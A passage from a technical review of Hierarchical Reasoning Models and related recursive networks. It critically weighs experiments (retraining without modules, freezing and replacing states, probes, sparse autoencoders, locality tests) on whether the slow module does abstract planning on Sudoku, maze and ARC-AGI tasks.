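Wang and colleagues describe the slow module as doing abstract planning and the fast one as doing detailed computation. They support this partly with measurements of how much each state changes per step. The slow state settled gradually, while the fast state settled within each cycle and then jumped when the slow module updated. They argue that these restarts keep the network computing for longer than an ordinary recurrent network, which settles early.

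The jumps show that the schedule works as intended, but they are not evidence of planning, because any module that settles under a constant input will jump when that input changes. Wang and colleagues' mathematics also shows why the slow module can't be read from its own weights alone. If the fast state settles completely in each cycle, they can write the next slow state as a function of only the previous slow state and the puzzle. But that function contains the weights of both modules, as in the shortened equation that Tikhonov's theorem gives for a fast and a slow unit.

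Their other evidence is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a state's activity varies in. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio estimates how many directions a network's states vary in. It equals k when the variance is split equally among k directions, but it is only about 1.2 when two directions have variances of 9 and 1. Wang and colleagues computed it from the states of a trained network as it solved 100 Sudoku puzzles, and from those of an untrained copy given the same input.

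| | Slow module | Fast module |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 89.95 | 30.22 |
| Untrained network | 40.75 | 42.09 |

The slow module's ratio also grew as they included more puzzles, while the fast module's stayed about the same. They compare this to the mouse cortex, where activity in areas higher in the hierarchy varies in more directions.

The update schedule alone can't explain the difference, because the untrained network had the same schedule and didn't show it. But the two modules also have different roles in training. The output layer has to read a different solution for every puzzle from the slow state, so that state must vary in many directions. The same gap might appear if both modules updated at every step. The ratio also doesn't show which variables a state carries, and a state with a ratio of 30 could still contain a lot of information about the solution. Wang and colleagues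 call this evidence correlational.

### Training without a slow module

The first outside test was *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of tasks from the first version of the benchmark, so its performance was real. ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. The two performed equally well with only one pass. HRM did better with more passes, though the gap narrowed as the number of passes grew further, and HRM also used more computation.

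Repeating the pass mattered much more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. A network trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one, so much of the benefit came from training. The replacement transformer was still a recurrent network, because it refined its own earlier result, but it had no second module or second speed.

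Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) made a similar change to HRM two months later in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. They replaced the two four-layer modules with a single eight-layer fast module that updated at every step. This version performed about as well as the original or slightly better, and training took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) the same month. TRM keeps part of the two-level design. It has two states, but a single two-layer network updates both. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) gives TRM's equations, which match HRM's except that F and S are identical. With 7 million weights, TRM scored 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the second. ARC Prize had measured 2% for HRM on the second version's hidden tasks. On the hard Sudoku puzzles, Es'kin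 and Smorkalov list 87.4% for TRM and 55.0% for HRM.

Good performance on these tasks therefore doesn't require a slow module with its own weights. But the merger alone may not explain TRM's lead, because Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed how errors propagate back through the updates and averaged the weights during training.

TRM also changes the interpretation of the two states. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes the slow state as the current answer and the fast state as a latent state for working it out. Adding more latent states lowered Sudoku accuracy from 87.4% to 77.6%. The same paper describes the Simple Recursive Model, whose inventors suspected that the answer state helps because it gives later updates access to an earlier stage of the computation. They replaced the answer state with a connection that computes a term from the state at the start of each pass and adds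 it to every update. On this account, the slow state is useful because it preserves an earlier result, and it does not need to represent an abstract plan.

### Freezing the slow module in a trained language model

Han (2026), in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, adapted HRM into a model with about 1.2 billion weights that predicts the next word or word fragment in web text. As in the original, the slow module gets information about the text only through the fast one. But this version's output layer receives a weighted mixture of the slow state, the fast state and the encoded text.

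After training, Han froze the slow module at its starting state and measured the loss, in nats, on eight passages of 1,024 tokens each. Each additional nat divides the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token by about 2.7.

| Fast updates | Slow updates | Normal loss | Loss with slow module frozen | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4.375 | 5.281 | 0.906 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.375 | 5.938 | 1.563 |
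| 12 | 4 | 4.313 | 8.313 | 4.000 |

An increase of 4 nats in loss divides the probability typically assigned to the correct output by about 55, so the largest network was almost useless without a working slow module. Han concludes that the two-speed hierarchy is essential.

The choice of frozen value makes the size of the effect hard to interpret. The starting state is the same random vector for every token, with a norm of 56.6. Normally, the first slow update reduces the norm to 10.2, after which it stays between about 7 and 9. Freezing therefore removes what the slow module had computed, but it also keeps adding a very large, unfamiliar signal to the fast module's input. The number of fast updates that run with the wrong slow state is 2, 4 and 9 in the three networks, and the increase is between 0.39 and 0.45 nats for each of them. Either the lost computation or the added signal could produce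 this pattern. Han could have separated the two by freezing the slow state at its average value late in the computation, or by substituting the slow state from another passage.

Han also tracked the cosine similarity between the two states, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the largest network it rose from 0.048 to 0.390 over the 12 steps, and Han describes the slow state as converging towards the fast one. But the two states were still 67 degrees apart at the end, and the fast state's direction accounted for only 15% of the slow state's squared length, so the slow state had not become a copy of the fast one.

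A further experiment casts doubt on whether the slow module needs to update less often than the fast one. Han trained versions with four slow updates and varied the number of fast updates before each one (T). The lowest loss, 4.081, came with the fewest fast updates, T = 1, where both modules update equally often. The loss was 4.20 with T = 2 or 3 and 4.13 with T = 6. The T = 1 network may have had an advantage in training, because errors traveled back through half of its steps, compared with only a sixth of the steps at T = 3.

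Han's main argument for the hierarchy is a comparison with a Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly. With about the same number of weights, the Universal Transformer stalled at a loss of 7.6, while the two-speed network reached 4.18. This seems to contradict the studies of puzzle solvers. But the Universal Transformer's loss rose from 6.4 with 474 million weights to 7.6 with 820 million, which looks more like a failure to train than a limit of using one speed. Han counters that different learning rates and starting weights led to the same plateau. The two-speed network also had gates that limited how far each update could move its state, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed or hierarchy.

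### Why a module can be both essential and unnecessary

Retraining without a module tests whether some other set of weights can do the task, while freezing a module in a trained network tests whether the network's present weights depend on that module.

Suppose a network has learned to output 5 by adding 8 from its slow module to −3 from its fast one. If the slow module is then fixed at 0, the network outputs −3. Yet a new network with only a fast module can learn to output 5. The first network needed its slow module because the fast module had adapted to it during training.

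In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang report both results for the same task, so the difference between Ge and colleagues' puzzle solvers and Han's language model may not be explained by the tasks. They trained an eight-layer transformer with a single recurrent state on the hard Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 51.4% of them, slightly more than HRM. A transformer that made only one pass solved at most 0.4%. But setting the trained HRM's slow state to zero at every pass reduced the share of correct cells by 19.3 percentage points.

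(The 51.4% comes from the best of several saved versions of the single-state network, and the others solved between 25% and 34%. It is good evidence that one state can be enough, but weak evidence that one state is better.)

The freezing and zeroing results matter more for understanding a trained HRM, because its slow module may have a definite role even if a different network could work without one.

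### Where the solution sits

Rodrigues and Kang looked for a separate role for the slow module in the released networks for Sudoku and mazes. They always ran all 16 passes (numbered 0 to 15) and intervened on one state at a time, setting it to zero, holding it fixed from some pass onward, or replacing it with the network's state at the same pass on another puzzle. The table gives the change in percentage points. For Sudoku, this is the change in the share of correct cells, normally about 80%. For mazes, it is the change in the share of predicted paths that validly connect start and goal, normally about 93%.

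| Intervention | Sudoku: slow | Sudoku: fast | Maze: slow | Maze: fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero at every pass | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Set to zero at the last pass only | −26.0 | −1.0 or less harm | −38.5 | −4.5 or less harm |
| Held fixed from pass 4 | −2.0 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Replaced at pass 4 | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Replaced at the last pass | −66.7 | −0.1 | −26 | −43 to −56 |

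On Sudoku, zeroing either module's state at every pass left 62.5% of cells correct. The single-pass transformer does about as well (61.9% at best), so both interventions may just have stopped the network from improving on its first attempt. The equal losses are therefore weak evidence that the modules contribute equally.

In the other interventions, replacing the fast state made little difference, but replacing the slow state at the last pass left only about 12% of cells correct. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in about 11% of cells, so this is roughly the score one would expect if the network had output the other puzzle's solution. Rodrigues and Kang did see the output shift towards the other puzzle, even overwriting digits given in the original. Replacing the slow state at pass 4 was nearly as damaging, although the network had eleven more passes and still received the correct puzzle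 at every fast update.

The slow state therefore holds the Sudoku solution as the network refines it. Consistent with this, freezing the slow state from near the start lowered the score by 9.1 points, but freezing it after several passes lowered the score only slightly. Moving a late slow state into an early pass of the same puzzle improved the score, though by less than one point.

Holding HRM's fast state fixed does no harm on Sudoku, but setting it to zero throughout does. The same was true of the slow units in the small rhythm-producing networks, where the other units needed a suitable constant input from them. HRM seems to need a reasonable fast state at each pass, but not an up-to-date one.

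### Why mazes look different

In the replacement test on mazes, substituting the fast state from another maze destroyed about half of the valid paths, while substituting the slow state had almost no effect until the end. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the fast state carries the path while the network computes it, and that the slow state matters mainly when the output layer reads it.

Zeroing alone would have suggested the opposite, because zeroing the slow state did more harm than zeroing the fast state. The two tests can give different results because the network receives the complete maze at every fast update. If the fast state is zero, the network can probably rebuild the path from the maze within the same pass. A fast state from another maze contains a competing path, which may be harder to correct than no path. The network cannot repair the slow state this way at the last pass, because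 the output comes directly from it.

Mazes also need much less refinement than Sudoku. The share of predicted paths that were valid rose from 24.7% after pass 0 to 88.7% after pass 1, then leveled off near 93%. Holding either state fixed after that could do little harm. On Sudoku, the network kept improving its answer over many passes and needed somewhere to store the partial solution.

The claim about the fast state in mazes is less secure than the one about Sudoku. The drop in valid paths shows that a state from another maze disrupted the network, but this may be because such a combination of states never occurred in training. On Sudoku, the output moved towards the other puzzle's solution, which confirms what the state contained. A matching test for mazes would count how many cells of the other maze's path appeared in the output.

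The comparison between tasks also rests on one trained network per task. Yamaguti and Nakamura found different mechanisms in networks that differed only in their starting weights, so another HRM trained on mazes might keep its path in the slow state. Testing whether the task determines the division between the modules would require several networks per task. The two released networks have the same design and timescale ratio, so the experiments already show that the slow module of an HRM does not always hold the solution.

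### Variables that can be decoded from both modules

Rodrigues and Kang also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a variable from a weighted sum of a state's numbers. At the last pass, the probes were 88.3% accurate on the slow state and 88.2% accurate on the fast one at predicting whether a Sudoku cell broke the rule for its row. The scores for columns and boxes were equally close. Decoding alone therefore would not have shown that replacing one state is disastrous while replacing the other is nearly harmless.

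Some of the scores are also close to the base rate. Probes identified whether a cell was correct with 82.5% accuracy from the slow state and 83.3% from the fast one. But about 82% of cells are correct by then, so a classifier that always answered "correct" would do about as well on a typical sample. For valid maze paths, the scores were 95.7% and 92.1%, respectively, and about 93% of paths are valid.

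To find out whether the network uses what the probes detect, they removed each probe's direction from the state. If w is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, and z is the state at one position, the new state is

z − (z·w) w

Removing the direction w makes that probe useless but leaves everything orthogonal to w unchanged. On Sudoku and mazes, this changed the answers only slightly, and no more than removing random directions did, so the network does not depend on the directions that the probes found.

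The network may still depend on the variables. Each state has 512 dimensions per position, and the same information can be present along many directions. When Rodrigues and Kang retrained the same Sudoku probe from different starting points, the directions they found had a cosine similarity of only about 0.71. Removing one such direction leaves another with 70% of its length, so the network could still detect a broken rule. A stronger test would keep removing directions until no new probe could decode the variable, then measure how much the network's performance drops.

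They next tried sparse autoencoders, which represent a state as a combination of a few active features from a large set, here 2,048. They were looking for a small group of features that accounts for most of the model's performance. They set the 50 most active features to zero, converted the result back into a state, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from zeroing 50 random features.

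| Task | 50 most active removed | 50 random removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Maze, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2, correct colors | +1.27 | +1.28 |

Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is spread across the whole state rather than controlled by a small set of features. The equal scores have a simpler explanation. By their count, 1,799 of the 2,048 features in the Sudoku autoencoder were active less than 0.1% of the time or never. If the random sets came from the whole collection, about 44 of the 50 features in each set did almost nothing, and removing them should have been nearly harmless. Much of the damage may then come from converting the state into features and back, which is never exact and affects both conditions equally. Comparing each result with that of an autoencoder with all its features kept would settle this.

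The same doubt applies to a control experiment on training. HRM normally learns from errors sent back through only the last update of each module, and Rodrigues and Kang wondered whether this shortcut prevents distinct features from forming. They trained one network with the shortcut and one with errors sent back through every update in a pass. In the first network, removing the 50 most active features lowered the score by 1.59 points, and removing random ones lowered it by 1.37. In the second, the drops were 29.64 and 29.63. The shortcut is therefore unlikely to explain why removing active features and removing random ones have about the same effect, but so close a match at nearly 30 points again suggests a shared cause unrelated to which features were removed.

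None of this weakens the result from replacing whole states, because that method uses neither probes nor features. Rodrigues and Kang located the Sudoku solution in a module but did not identify which parts of that module encode it.

### Whether the slow module settles on its own

Across 200 Sudoku puzzles, the change in HRM's slow state per pass shrank from about 3.0 to 0.09 on the puzzles the model solved, but the state did not settle on those it failed. A researcher could use this failure to settle as a warning that the model may not solve a puzzle, without decoding what the state represents.

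The cause of the settling does not lie in the slow module alone. In the equations that Es'kin and Smorkalov give, a resting point has to satisfy two conditions together:

fast = F( fast + slow + x )

slow = S( fast + slow )

The puzzle appears only in the first condition, so where the slow state comes to rest depends on the fast module's weights. Es'kin and Smorkalov rewrote the updates as differential equations and added training terms that push the state towards a stable resting point. Their model, with 5 million weights, solved 93.7% of the hard Sudoku puzzles. They also made several other changes, including adding a term that keeps the states for different puzzles apart, so the gain can't be attributed to stability alone. But it came from controlling how the whole system settles, not from making the two speeds more different.

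### How far a change in each module spreads

If the slow module holds a global plan and the fast one handles local detail, a change to one cell should spread widely through the slow state and stay nearby in the fast one. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) tested this in the released versions of HRM and TRM in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*. They added random noise to the state at a single position and measured what share of the resulting change fell within that position's neighborhood. For mazes, the neighborhood was the cell and its neighbors along the path, and for Sudoku it was the 3-by-3 box.

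| TRM | Share expected by chance | Fast state to fast state | Slow state to slow state, same cycle | Slow state to slow state, across cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.580 | 0.039 |
| Sudoku | 0.111 | 0.154 | 0.193 | 0.210 |

On mazes, more than half of a change to the slow state stayed in the neighborhood within a cycle, while a change to the fast state spread almost everywhere. This is nearly the reverse of the expected result. In all six combinations of model and task, the slow state was at least as local as the fast one, although the two were nearly equal for HRM on Sudoku.

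Because TRM uses the same weights for both updates, the contrast on mazes must come from the states themselves and when the network updates them, not from one module having learned local rules and the other global ones. On mazes, a change to the slow state had spread by the next cycle almost as widely as chance would predict. Much of this spreading probably happens through the fast state, which updates several times between slow updates and takes the slow state as input each time. On Sudoku there was no such spreading, and the share of the change that stayed in the box was still nearly twice the chance level in the next cycle.

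Miyanishi and Morimura's second measurement gave a different result for HRM. They used the Jacobian, which describes the effect of very small changes, to measure what share of each position's new value depended on its own old value. By this measure HRM's fast module was more local than its slow one, as Wang and colleagues' description would suggest, with shares of 0.331 against 0.225 on mazes and 0.289 against 0.205 on Sudoku. For TRM on mazes, the slow state was again more local, at 0.701 against 0.576 for the fast state.

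The two measurements don't strictly contradict each other, because they use changes of different sizes and define "nearby" differently. Miyanishi and Morimura give more weight to the noise test because its changes are large enough to affect the network's behavior. But if the modules' ranking from local to global depends on the size of the change, then "local" and "global" are not fixed properties of HRM's fast and slow modules.
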